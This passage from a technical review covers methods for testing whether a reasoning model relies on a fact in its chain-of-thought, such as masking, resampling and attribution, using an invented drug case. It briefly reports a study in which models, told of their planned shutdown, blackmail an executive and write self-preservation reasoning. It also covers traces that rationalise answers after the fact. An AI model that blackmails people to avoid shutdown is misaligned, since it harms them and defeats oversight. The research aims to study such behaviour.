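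The model also needs nearly all of the original sentences to solve an arithmetic question, so researchers know in advance which sentences a test should identify as important. They can't know this for the Brooks indictment, because the quantity might be decisive for one model and unnecessary for another.

### Removing half the text at random

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a task called thought attribution. The researcher scores each part of the trace by how much it influenced a chosen sentence of the model's final response. If the prompt includes a text to reason about, the researcher scores the parts of that text too. A part counts as influential if removing it would make the response less probable.

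The removals work differently from AttriCoT's. For each run, the software decides separately for every source, with a probability of one half, whether to block attention to it in all layers. A linear model then learns to predict the effect of each random combination. A fact and its one restatement disappear together in about a quarter of the runs, so this design regularly sees the condition that single removal leaves out. In the two-by-two example, a least-squares fit to the log probabilities would give scores near 1.15 and 1.25, so both copies get substantial credit. (Cohen-Wang and colleagues transform the probabilities differently, so their actual numbers would differ.)

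The advantage fades as the number of copies grows. Suppose a fact has k copies, any one of which is enough, and removing all of them has an effect E. One copy then makes a difference only when all the others happen to be missing, so its coefficient in the linear model is

E / 2ᵏ⁻¹.

With two copies of a fact, each copy's score is half of the full effect, E. With three, each scores a quarter of E, and the scores total 75% of E. With five, each scores a sixteenth, and the total is 31%. The more often a model repeats a fact, the less important it looks in these scores. Shapley values avoid this problem because they always add up to the full effect.

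Fitting a new linear model to every response is slow, since it takes dozens of passes through the language model each time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore developed AT2, which learns once how much to trust each attention head. AT2's score for a source is

Σₕ θₕ × (attention from the response to the source in head h),

where the sum runs over all the heads in the model. To learn the weights θ, the researchers ran 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples, or 64,000 passes in total. On one model they timed, scoring a new response then took less than half as long as a single pass.

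AT2 can give a source a high score only if heads with large weights attend to it. If the model attends to "he had 47 grams" in its trace when it writes the response, that restatement gets a high score and the indictment gets a low one, even when either copy would have been enough. The judge could infer from the restatement's high score that the model had probably drawn on the quantity, but she could infer very little from the indictment's low score.

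The researchers tested thought attribution on a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters, using questions that require reasoning about a paragraph and questions that ask for opinions on global issues. AT2 did better than averaging the attention of all heads, which may partly explain why JeaniceK and colleagues had trouble using attention as a guide. It also did about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each response using many removals.

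One of their two measures can miss redundancy entirely. It takes a set of random removals, adds up the scores of the sources that remain in each, and calculates the rank correlation between those sums and the actual probabilities. With scores of 1.15 and 1.25, the sums for the four conditions in the two-by-two example are 2.4, 1.25, 1.15 and 0, and the actual log probabilities are −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −2.9. Both lists are in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the linear model wrongly implies that removing one copy lowers the log probability about half as much as removing both. Their other measure, the drop in log probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources, would catch a redundant pair if both copies were among the five.

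Thought attribution also concerns the final response, not the inferences inside the trace. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the response is often a highly distilled version of the trace, so the same copying problem can arise between the two. If the model ended with "Brooks had 47 grams, which is over the threshold", that sentence would depend heavily on the places in the trace where the model had already written this. The high scores would show what the response had copied, but not whether the quantity had affected the verdict.

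They also distinguish influence from corroboration. A source corroborates a statement if it supports that statement, whether or not the model relied on the source. The indictment corroborates any correct sentence about the 47 grams, and citing it would help a judge check that sentence. The citation would be just as accurate if the model had convicted Brooks because of the paraphernalia and added the quantity afterwards.

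## Removing a fact together with its restatements

JeaniceK and colleagues proposed removing a fact together with its restatements as a remedy for this problem, but did not try it. In the Brooks case, the difficult part is deciding which sentences restate the quantity, because a sentence in a real trace often contains both a restatement and a conclusion.

### The procedure

In a fixed-trace version of the test, the researcher would:

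1. Choose a source fact and find every place in the prompt that states it.
2. Find every restatement of it in the trace.
3. Mask the fact and all its restatements together.
4. Measure how the probabilities of later sentences change, counting only the words that express something new.
5. Append "VERDICT:" at a chosen point in the trace and measure the verdict leaning.
6. Repeat the measurements with only the fact masked, with only the restatements masked, and with the same amount of unrelated text masked.

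Steps 3 and 5 use published techniques. JeaniceK and colleagues deleted sentences and, in a separate analysis, measured verdict leaning, while Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to sentences. Step 6 takes the four conditions that show whether copies can substitute for each other and adds a control from research on image questions. Steps 2 and 4 are a synthesis of tools that researchers built for other purposes, and they would need testing on court cases.

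### Finding the restatements

The easiest way to find restatements of a fact is to search for words they share with it. A search for "47" finds sentence 17 of the Brooks trace ("whether 47 grams, especially with the paraphernalia, indicates intent to distribute") but misses sentence 19, which uses only the phrase "the amount".

A researcher could catch paraphrases like that one with embedding similarity, by flagging sentences whose vectors are close enough to that of a source fact. The cutoff of 0.8 that Bogdan and colleagues used may not suit court cases, so the test would need its own cutoff, based on sentences labelled by people. This method could also flag a sentence that contradicts the fact. "The amount is above the threshold" and "the amount is below the threshold" share almost all their words and may have similar vectors.

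Entailment is stricter. One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. A one-way entailment test can't distinguish a restatement from a valid inference, because the indictment entails both. Anyone who accepts that Brooks had 47 grams and that the threshold is 28 must accept that he was 19 grams over. A one-way test would label that inference a restatement and mask it, even though it is what the researcher wants to measure. A two-way test avoids this, since "19 grams over" doesn't entail that he had 47 grams.

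The two-way test can miss a restatement when a long sentence combines several claims. One sentence of the indictment says that the 47 grams is above the threshold, that exceeding the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, and that the threshold is 28 grams. Sentence 19 doesn't entail all of that, so the test would not count it as a restatement. Splitting both texts into single claims helps, because "The amount is above the threshold" then matches one claim in the indictment in both directions.

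A researcher could use word overlap and similarity to collect a broad set of candidates, apply the two-way test to each claim in them, and have a person check the doubtful ones. A single missed copy could spoil the test. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models a prompt that assigned a value to a key, continued with filler text full of a competing value, and then asked for the original value. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 prompts correctly. When they restated the original value every 128 tokens, it answered 399 correctly.

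The original statement was present both times, so the gain came from adding the restatements. In a long trace, the last restatement of a fact might be more useful to the model than the indictment. Karim and colleagues designed a control that inserts irrelevant statements in the same format, but they don't report results for it, so the format may have contributed to the gain.

### Four sentences from the Brooks trace

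Four sentences from the published trace show what the researcher would face when removing the quantity.

| Sentence | What it repeats from the indictment | What the model changed or added | Edit that removes the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The threshold is 28 grams, and Brooks is above it | It misstates what Brooks has to rebut | Cut "which Brooks exceeds" |
| 17 | The 47 grams, the paraphernalia and the dispute about intent | It calls this the main issue | Change "47 grams" to "the amount" |
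| 19 | The amount is above the threshold, and the paraphernalia suggests distribution | Nothing of substance | Cut the clause about the threshold |
| 24 | The amount is over the threshold, and Brooks uses a lot | It suggests that his usage might support his story | Cut the opening clause |

Sentence 19 is a restatement, and so is sentence 17, except for its judgment about what matters most. Sentence 24 combines a restatement with an inference. Sentence 3 is a garbled restatement that is easy to mistake for an inference, because "which Brooks exceeds" seems to require comparing 47 with 28. The indictment already makes that comparison, so the model could have copied it.

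If the researcher removes too little, the model can still use what remains of the fact. If she removes every "47" but leaves "which Brooks exceeds" in sentence 3, the model can no longer find the exact quantity, but it can still tell that the amount is more than 28 grams, which is enough to write that Brooks is over the threshold.

If the researcher removes too much text, she also removes inferences. Deleting all of sentence 24 removes the suggestion about Brooks's usage, which is one of the few inferences in these sentences. Deleting whole sentences can also remove other facts. The indictment gives the 28-gram threshold in the same sentence as the second mention of the 47 grams, so deleting that sentence removes both numbers. If "19 grams over" then became less probable, the cause could be the missing threshold. The researcher therefore needs to edit clauses or single words.

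### Scoring only what is new

Even a careful edit leaves the target sentence full of words that the model could copy or guess. In the invented inference "that is 19 grams over the threshold", the word "threshold" appears throughout the indictment and "grams" is easy to predict. Only "19" has to come from a calculation. The score should therefore be the change in the log probability of that number alone:

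score = log p(19 | full text) − log p(19 | quantity and restatements masked).

Suppose the probability of "19" falls from 0.6 to 0.03 and the probabilities of the other words don't change. The score is ln 20, or about 3.0. Averaged over a seven-token sentence, the same change would be only 0.43, which a small disturbance to the wording could hide.

"19" is clean evidence that the model used the quantity only the first time the model writes it. After that, the model can copy "19" or add 28 to recover the quantity. If a researcher leaves "19 grams over" in the trace when measuring the verdict leaning, she measures only the quantity's influence outside that inference. Masking the inference too removes the remaining information about the quantity, but also part of the model's reasoning. It would make sense to report both results, since they measure different things.

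The four published sentences contain no derived number. Sentence 24 adds only that Brooks's usage "might support" his claim, and it isn't obvious whether masking the quantity should make those words more or less probable. Changing the quantity instead of masking it gives a clearer prediction.

### Four ways to take a fact out

Deletion is the simplest method, but it can leave text that makes little sense. For example, "the amount is above the threshold" refers to nothing if no sentence gives an amount. Neutral replacement, such as changing "47 grams" to "a quantity", keeps the text grammatical and about the same length. The indictment still reads oddly, though, because a real one would give the weight. Attention blocking leaves the text intact but gives the model unfamiliar input.

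In the fourth method, consistent substitution, the researcher changes the quantity everywhere it appears. If 47 grams becomes 20, the inference should reverse, and the model should favour "8 grams under the threshold". If the model had ignored the quantity, the substitution should not affect which conclusion it favours.

To keep the case consistent, the researcher also has to change the indictment's statement that the amount is above the threshold, as well as sentences 3, 19 and 24. But changing "above" to "below" in these places writes the reversed conclusion into the text. The test can still show whether the model calculates the number 8, but not whether it worked out for itself that Brooks was below the threshold.

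Changing 47 grams to 400 avoids much of this. Every statement that Brooks is over the threshold remains true, so only the number has to change, and the derived number should become 372. At the rate Brooks claims to use cocaine, 400 grams would last him more than three months instead of about two weeks. If the model used the quantity when it weighed his story, the words "might support" in sentence 24 should also become less probable, and the verdict leaning should move towards "guilty".

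A useful score compares the two candidate numbers under the two quantities:

score = log [p(19) / p(372)] with 47 grams − log [p(19) / p(372)] with 400 grams.

Suppose that with 47 grams the model gives "19" a probability of 0.6 and "372" a probability of 0.001, and that with 400 grams the figures are 0.002 and 0.5. The first term is about 6.4 and the second about −5.5, so the score is 11.9. If the quantity made no difference to either number, the score would be zero. (This assumes that each number is a single token.)

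A missed copy still gives the model the original quantity after deletion, but after substitution it contradicts the rest of the text, and the model might follow either figure.

### A fact can survive in the hidden states

With attention blocking, the researcher also has to decide which tokens to block from attending to the fact. Blocking only the target sentence may not be enough, because the vectors of other tokens, also called their hidden states, can contain information from earlier tokens. If the full stop after "he had 47 grams" has attended to "47", the target sentence could get the quantity from the full stop.

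*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) clearly measures this in a model that answers questions about images. The prompt contains a word for a shape, and the model answers with a letter immediately after a colon.

| Tokens blocked from attending to the shape word | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The colon only | 99.7% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon only | 90.6% |
| Every later token | 25.3% |

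The first two blocks changed 0.3% and 9.4% of the answers, but blocking every later token changed 74.7%. The information could reach the colon directly or through the tokens in between, and each route could largely replace the other. Blocking only the colon would have made it look as if the model hardly used the shape word.

Even meaningless tokens may pass information along. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied filler tokens, which are irrelevant text placed between a question and its answer. Without filler, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it was only 3–4% in that layer, while attention from the answer to the filler was 13% with 10 filler tokens and 18% with 100. The filler tokens also attended to the question, and the paper describes this pattern as a relay from question to filler to answer.

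Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, show why a gain from filler doesn't prove that the filler carried information about the question. They had Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers without writing any reasoning. With no worked examples in the prompt, filler that counted upwards raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler had no access to the question in that test, so the gain must have had another cause, such as a change in positions or in how the model distributed its attention.

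Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler from one part of the text at a time, such as the question or the worked examples. Accuracy always changed by less than three points, and sometimes rose. With 1,000 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many of these changes could be noise. They conclude that no single route accounts for the whole benefit.

If blocking one route to a fact doesn't change the result, the fact may have influenced the result through another route, or the result may never have depended on it. To remove the fact properly, the researcher has to block every later token, starting with the next one, from attending to it in every layer. To test the fact and its restatements together, she has to do the same for each restatement.

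Finding a fact in the hidden states doesn't show that the model used it, either. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value in one version of the key task, Karim and colleagues could still use a simple classifier to recover the correct value from its last layer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

### Redacting the evidence that a step cites

Karim and colleagues also developed an audit of reasoning traces that comes close to joint removal. A model writes its trace as a list of steps, each of which makes a claim, cites passages to support it, and can state a confidence level. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that the evidence supports the claim. The software then replaces the text of the cited passages with "REDACTED", and the verifier estimates the probability again.

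Let p₁ be the verifier's estimate with the evidence, p₀ its estimate without it, and c the confidence that the step claims. The audit compares two quantities:

required = D( Ber(c) ‖ Ber(p₀) )

observed = D( Ber(p₁) ‖ Ber(p₀) ).

D is the KL divergence, and Ber(p) is the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" with probability p. The first quantity is how far the evidence would have to move the verifier to justify the claimed confidence, and the second is how far the evidence did move it. The audit flags the step if the second is smaller than the first.

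Suppose a step says that Brooks was 19 grams over the threshold and claims a confidence of 0.75. The verifier gives this statement a probability of 0.9 with the evidence and 0.1 without it. The required value is then about 1.19 and the observed value about 1.76, so the step passes. Suppose another step says, with the same confidence, that police had a warrant, and the verifier gives it 0.9 with the evidence and 0.85 without it. The observed value is about 0.01 and the required value about 0.03, so the audit flags the step. This is the right result for this purpose, because the verifier could guess the warrant without the evidence.

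The researchers tested the audit on QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions, with traces from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used a fixed target of 0.75 for c and removed the evidence in four ways:

| How they removed the evidence | Passed the audit | Accuracy when passed | Accuracy when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the passages | 29.3% | 82.4% | 59.4% |
| Replaced them with "REDACTED" | 27.4% | 81.2% | 60.4% |
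| Masked them at the same length | 26.0% | 84.4% | 59.7% |
| Gave no evidence at all | 22.8% | 79.8% | 62.1% |
| Required a pass under all four | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

The gap in accuracy is large, and it depends little on how the researchers removed the evidence. Requiring a pass under all four methods is sensible, and a joint-removal test could do the same. The model still answered about 60% of the flagged questions correctly, so a flag is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The audit separated correct answers from wrong ones more sharply on a version of the key task with 2,048 tokens of filler. Mistral-7B was right 99.5% of the time when its trace passed and 63.7% of the time when it didn't.

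Evidence against a claim can help it pass under these formulas, because KL divergence measures how far the verifier's estimate moves but not which way. Karim and colleagues don't discuss this weakness. If the evidence lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, the observed value is about 0.37, while the required value is only 0.13. The verifier also labels claims as supported or contradicted, which may catch such cases, but anyone who uses the formulas alone should check that p₁ is higher than p₀.

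In the Brooks case, the audit is also limited because it redacts only the passages that a step cites. The 47 grams appear twice in the indictment, so if a step cites only one of those passages, the audit would leave the other in view and might flag a good inference. The fourth method in the table avoids this problem by withholding all the evidence.

The other, more basic limit is that the scores come from the verifier, so they show whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the model that wrote the trace relied on it. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass the audit with a trace that rationalises its answer after the fact. Joint removal would instead measure the probabilities of the model that reached the verdict.

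### Masking the same amount of unrelated text

Masking any part of a trace may disturb the model, so the effect of removing a fact means little without a comparison. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied why vision-language models become overconfident after reasoning. They suspected that a model is surer of its answer when the answer has already appeared in the trace. To test this, they took 3,900 traces that contained Qwen3-VL-8B's answer, masked every exact occurrence of it, and recalculated the model's confidence in that answer. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

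Their main measure shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

| What the model received | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| No trace (the model answered without reasoning) | 0.498 |

Masking the answer raised the score by 0.334, but random masking raised it by 0.069, so about a fifth of the improvement could have come from masking in general, and the rest is specific to the answer. Welch and colleagues masked all the exact copies together, which is also a kind of joint removal, but they removed the model's answer rather than a source fact and left paraphrases in place. They suggest that the remaining gap between the masked traces and no trace reflects commitment to the answer beyond its exact mentions. That gap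 was larger on another measure of confidence, at 0.329 against 0.481.

Masking random tokens isn't always a neutral control. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, it made the ranking substantially worse. Welch and colleagues suggest that it may have disrupted tokens that the solutions needed. In the Brooks trace, a random selection could include "28", which the model also needs to calculate 19.

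A better control would mask other facts that resemble the quantity but shouldn't affect the target. For "19 grams over", the researcher could mask Brooks's daily usage of 3 to 4 grams and its restatements. That figure is also in grams, but the calculation doesn't use it. She should match the length and position of the masked text as closely as possible, and repeat the comparison with several other facts, because any one of them might affect the target unexpectedly.

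### Removing stated answers

A stated conclusion can hide the influence of the steps before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) examined a common experiment in which researchers insert errors into part of a worked solution and measure how much accuracy falls. Solutions in benchmarks such as GSM8K often end with a line like "The answer is 24". Garcia suspected that errors near the end do the most damage because they change that line.

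When Garcia corrupted the last third of 300 GSM8K solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When he first removed the answer line and left the reasoning intact, the same kind of corruption reduced accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. He calls this a 19-fold reduction. That ratio is imprecise, because 4 points is only about 12 problems, but the difference between 76 and 4 is too large to doubt. On 60 synthetic problems whose solutions didn't state the answer at the end, corrupting the first third, rather than the last, caused the large drop, of 77 points.

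Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did so about 1% of the time. The study used finished solutions with explicit answer lines, and Garcia doesn't claim that the results apply to every trace. His tests of models while they wrote their solutions suggest that the models rarely settled on an answer early, so the problem seems to arise when a model reads a completed solution, as it does in a fixed-trace test.

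Sentence 26 of the Brooks trace begins "So, I'm leaning towards innocent". If the researcher appends "VERDICT:" after it, the model could copy its verdict from that sentence, and removing the quantity would appear to make no difference. The masking results came from an 8-billion-parameter model, close in size to the models that most often followed a stated answer. The researcher should measure the model's leaning before sentence 26 and mask any earlier sentence that announces a verdict.

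Garcia also recommends testing the model on the question alone, because a model that can answer without the written solution will seem unaffected by changes to that solution. In the Brooks case, the researcher could append "VERDICT:" directly to the indictment, with and without the quantity. This would show how much the quantity affects the verdict before the model has written any reasoning.

### Choosing facts that the model can't guess

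Removing a fact proves little if the model can guess it from the rest of the case. With all the figures removed, the indictment still charges Brooks with intent to distribute, and he still says he bought in bulk for a discount. A model could infer from this that the amount was large, and perhaps over the threshold, but it would have no good way to guess that it was 47 grams.

The evidence-free condition in the audit by Karim and colleagues offers a way to check whether a model can guess a masked fact. On QuALITY, the verifier's mean estimate that the evidence supported a claim was 0.40 with the evidence and 0.04 without it, so it could rarely guess. For court cases, the researcher could mask a quantity, ask the model to fill it in, and discard facts that it guesses correctly too often.

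She could also create many versions of the Brooks case, each with a quantity drawn at random from 31 to 99 grams. Every quantity would be over the threshold, so the rest of the indictment could stay the same. A model that couldn't find the quantity would have about a 1 in 69 chance of picking the right excess over 28 grams. If a model did much better than that after joint removal, some copy of the quantity must have survived.

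### The test can change what the model does

More troubling, a model may respond to the tampering itself. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the addition of three-digit numbers. The model adds in steps, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed a digit so that the second step began with 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 instead of 541. It followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, averaged over the five kinds of step they tested.

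For the kind of step in this example, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. When the researchers forced it to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered runs on other problems, the figure rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from altered runs, it was 14.7%, so fixing the attention doesn't by itself explain the rise. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration and shifts its attention in response. A step may therefore affect the answer in an ordinary run even if altering it has little effect.

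The 73.3% may not be the true level of reliance, because forcing an attention pattern on the model is also an intervention. The evidence comes from short addition problems in a standardised format, and most of the other steps showed a weaker effect. Still, the result fits what Macar and colleagues found about unnatural edits. If editing a trace produces no change, the researcher can't conclude from that alone that the model hadn't used the fact.

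The altered number in the addition problems was easy to detect because the previous step still showed 511 and the question still contained the original numbers. Consistent substitution would remove these contradictions, so it might cause less of this reaction, though Kang and colleagues didn't test that. Deletion seems riskier, because "19 grams over" would appear in a trace that no longer included any amount.

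A researcher could look for signs that the model has detected an edit. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an alteration, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they checked by hand. In one of their examples, the correction begins with "Wait". In the Brooks trace, a researcher could measure whether an edit makes "Wait" more probable as the next word. If it does, the model is probably reacting to the edit, and the other measurements need more caution.

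### What each outcome would support

This table applies when the target is an inference such as "that is 19 grams over the threshold" and the researcher scores only the derived number.

| Outcome | What it supports | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Joint removal makes "19" much less probable, and either single removal has little effect | The inference depends on the quantity, and the model could take it from either copy | Masking unrelated facts has a much smaller effect |
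| Joint removal makes "19" no less probable | The inference doesn't depend on the quantity | No copy survives, "19" doesn't appear earlier, and the model can't guess it |
| Joint removal and masking unrelated facts have similar effects | Nothing about this fact, since masking in general may explain the change | The unrelated facts really are irrelevant to the target |
| Changing 47 to 400 makes the model favour "372" over "19" | The model calculates from the quantity, which is the strongest evidence of use in a fixed trace | "372" doesn't appear anywhere in the edited text |
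| Changing 47 to 400 changes only the restatements | The model copies the quantity without using it in this inference | No "47" remains, and the model isn't reacting to the edit |
| The inference changes but the verdict leaning doesn't | The model uses the quantity in its reasoning, but other evidence may be enough for the verdict | No sentence before "VERDICT:" states a conclusion |
| The verdict leaning changes but no scored inference does | The quantity affects the verdict by a route that the scored sentences don't show | No inference has gone unscored |
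| The trace contains no derived content | Nothing about whether the model used the quantity, because there is no inference to score | Sentences that mix restatement with inference, such as sentence 24 |

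## Letting the model reason again without the evidence

A fixed-trace test scores text that the model might never have written. If a researcher removes every mention of the 47 grams from the Brooks indictment and trace, the remaining trace has gaps that the model can't repair. While generating a trace, a model can reread the indictment, restate the fact, or take another route to the same verdict. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally examine this kind of error correction. Regeneration tests allow error correction, so they come closer to how the model reaches a verdict, but the model may also undo the researcher's edit.

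### How models repair an edited trace

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how well nine open models recover. They used 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models had solved. They cut each model's own trace at one of five points, altered it there, and had the same model write the rest eight times. Some of the seven alterations were harmless, such as a correct step from another model. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or a false mathematical statement. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the correct answer.

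Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early alterations did more damage than late ones. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by their own reasoning.

Models often expressed doubt just after the alteration. When the researchers inserted a passage about slavery and the US Constitution, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its arithmetic problem. A classifier labelled about 15% of sentences in unaltered traces as expressing doubt. That share rose after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences.

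Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the trace up to the cut, only 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. This could be a problem when a language model rewrites the Brooks trace to leave out the quantity, because it might also remove hedges such as "might support", and that alone could change the verdict.

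These results don't show how often a model would return to the same verdict in an ambiguous case. Every problem had one correct answer, and the researchers kept only problems that the models could solve. The full problem also stayed in the prompt, so a fact removed from the trace was still available to the model.

Models can repair an altered trace, for example by correcting a wrong number, without realising that someone has changed it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models detected edits with only very modest accuracy and struggled to identify what had changed. They did about as well with other models' traces as with their own. These results make it less likely that models usually change their behaviour because they recognise an edit as tampering.

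Even a finished trace can preserve a fact after a researcher has edited every explicit statement of it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with an agent that handled log files, some of them locked. Editing the trace's statements about a file's lock had only 23% to 28% of the effect of swapping the entire trace, and it changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair of cases. One edited trace listed "alpha.log: unlocked" but still contained the conclusions that the agent shouldn't touch that file and that another file was the only unlocked one, and the agent followed them.

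Similarly, an edited Brooks trace would still be influenced by the quantity if it kept an inference such as "that is 19 grams over the threshold." Regenerating the trace without ever showing the model the quantity avoids this problem, because the model has to draw its conclusions without it.

### Replacements the model would have written

Macar and colleagues tested whether the source of replacement text matters. In their main scenario, a model acts as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, and let the model continue.

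The researchers call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model's trace, or came from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model propose many continuations and kept those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. A similar scenario about whistleblowing showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that artificial edits can understate or distort the influence of reasoning in decision-making tasks.

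The immediate effects on the text were less clear-cut:

| Type of insertion | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | Mathematics, no effect | Mathematics, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From another context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled from the model | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

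In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less often than other insertions, but it changed its plan only slightly more often after them. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A court case is closer to their decision-making tasks than to mathematics, so there is some reason to distrust handwritten edits to the Brooks trace, but not to assume that they always understate influence.

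The sentences may also have differed in content. One resampled insertion was "However, that's speculative", which comments on the idea just before it. A handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which would fit almost anywhere. Some of the larger effect might come from the objection being more specific rather than from the model having written it.

To apply this to the Brooks case, a researcher would cut the trace before "he had 47 grams", sample many possible next sentences, and choose one that doesn't mention the quantity. But the model might state the quantity two sentences later.

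### Counting how often content returns

Macar and colleagues measure such returns with a score called resilience. They resample from the position of a target sentence and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, the new sentence becomes the target, and they resample from there. The score is the number of rounds before the content stops returning, up to a fixed maximum.

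In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. They had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models tested.

The researchers then measured how much a sentence matters when its content is completely absent. They used only continuations in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the original. If A is the response with sentence Sᵢ present, A′ is the response after resampling, and Tⱼ is the new sentence at position j, the measure is

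importance++(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | for every j ≥ i, Tⱼ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ).

Ordinary resampling importance requires a difference only at position i. By that measure, all sentence categories in the blackmail scenario looked about equally important. The stricter measure gave higher scores to sentences that planned the blackmail, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an evenly split two-way verdict, scores in that range would correspond to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points.

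This is the closest published method to removing every restatement. Applied to the first restatement of the 47 grams, it would compare ordinary continuations with those in which the model never restates the quantity. It would catch paraphrases and later mentions that a single replacement misses. But the indictment would still contain the quantity, so the test would measure the effect of restating the fact in the reasoning, not the effect of the fact itself.

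### Unusual continuations and similarity thresholds

Continuations that never mention the quantity may differ from the others in ways unrelated to it. In an invented example, 20% of continuations are short, and of these, 80% end by finding Brooks guilty and 50% omit the quantity. The rest are long, and of these, 50% end by finding him guilty and 5% omit the quantity. Suppose that stating the quantity has no effect on the verdict within either group.

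The overall conviction rate is then 56%. Of every 100 traces, 14 omit the quantity (10 short and 4 long). The conviction rate among these 14 is 71%. The measure would assign the restatement an importance of about 0.05, even though it had no influence, because the filter has selected mostly short traces, which end in conviction more often. A researcher could check for this by comparing traces of similar length and content, but she can't be sure she has found every relevant difference.

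The result also depends on the similarity threshold. Macar and colleagues use the median similarity in their data, so the threshold depends on which sentences they compare. A court trace mentions the same drug, defendant and charge throughout, so even unrelated sentences may have similar vectors. Every later sentence has to pass the filter, so small error rates add up. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of unrelated sentences, it will keep only about 21% of the 30-sentence continuations that omit the quantity. Raising the threshold would keep more of them but also let through more disguised restatements.

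### Removing the fact before reasoning starts

The simplest way to prevent restatements is to remove the quantity from the indictment and have the model write the whole trace again. The model can't copy a number it hasn't seen, so the researcher doesn't need to find restatements or select unusual continuations. The difference in conviction rates between the full and reduced indictments is the total effect of the quantity on the verdict.

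Because every new trace is different, the researcher can't score a particular sentence such as "that is 19 grams over the threshold", but she can count how many traces reach that kind of conclusion under each indictment. She would need a consistent rule for what counts as one, because a model without the quantity might still write that Brooks probably had more than a personal supply.

The removal has to be complete. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examined legal benchmarks in which the documents often named the answer a model was supposed to predict. Its masking removed an average of 6 to 10 such names per document. On each of six tasks, a simple scan for the names then did no better than always choosing the most common answer. On one Dutch task, the scan's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 51.2%. But indirect clues remained, such as a case-number prefix that correlated with the answer. In the Brooks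 indictment, masking would also have to remove the statement that the amount is above the threshold.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, define the influence of supplied information by this kind of removal. Their definition applies to information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. They get one answer with the information present and four more without it. If the first answer matches the information, they label the information as follows:

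| Matching answers without the information | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential |
| 2 of 4 | Unscored |
| 3 or 4 of 4 | Not influential |

If the first answer doesn't match the information, they label it not influential.

This rule suits questions that a model answers consistently, but it would be unreliable when the verdict varies from run to run. Suppose the model convicts Brooks half the time whether or not the indictment gives the quantity. After a guilty verdict, there is about a 31% chance that at most one of the four new verdicts will be guilty. The rule would then label an irrelevant fact as influential. For ambiguous cases, a researcher should compare conviction rates over many traces instead of labelling individual verdicts.

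Zhou and colleagues also point out that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, as the quantity might if the paraphernalia were already enough to convict Brooks. The model may therefore have used information they label "not influential", because the label means only that they measured no change in the answer.

### Moving a trace to another prompt

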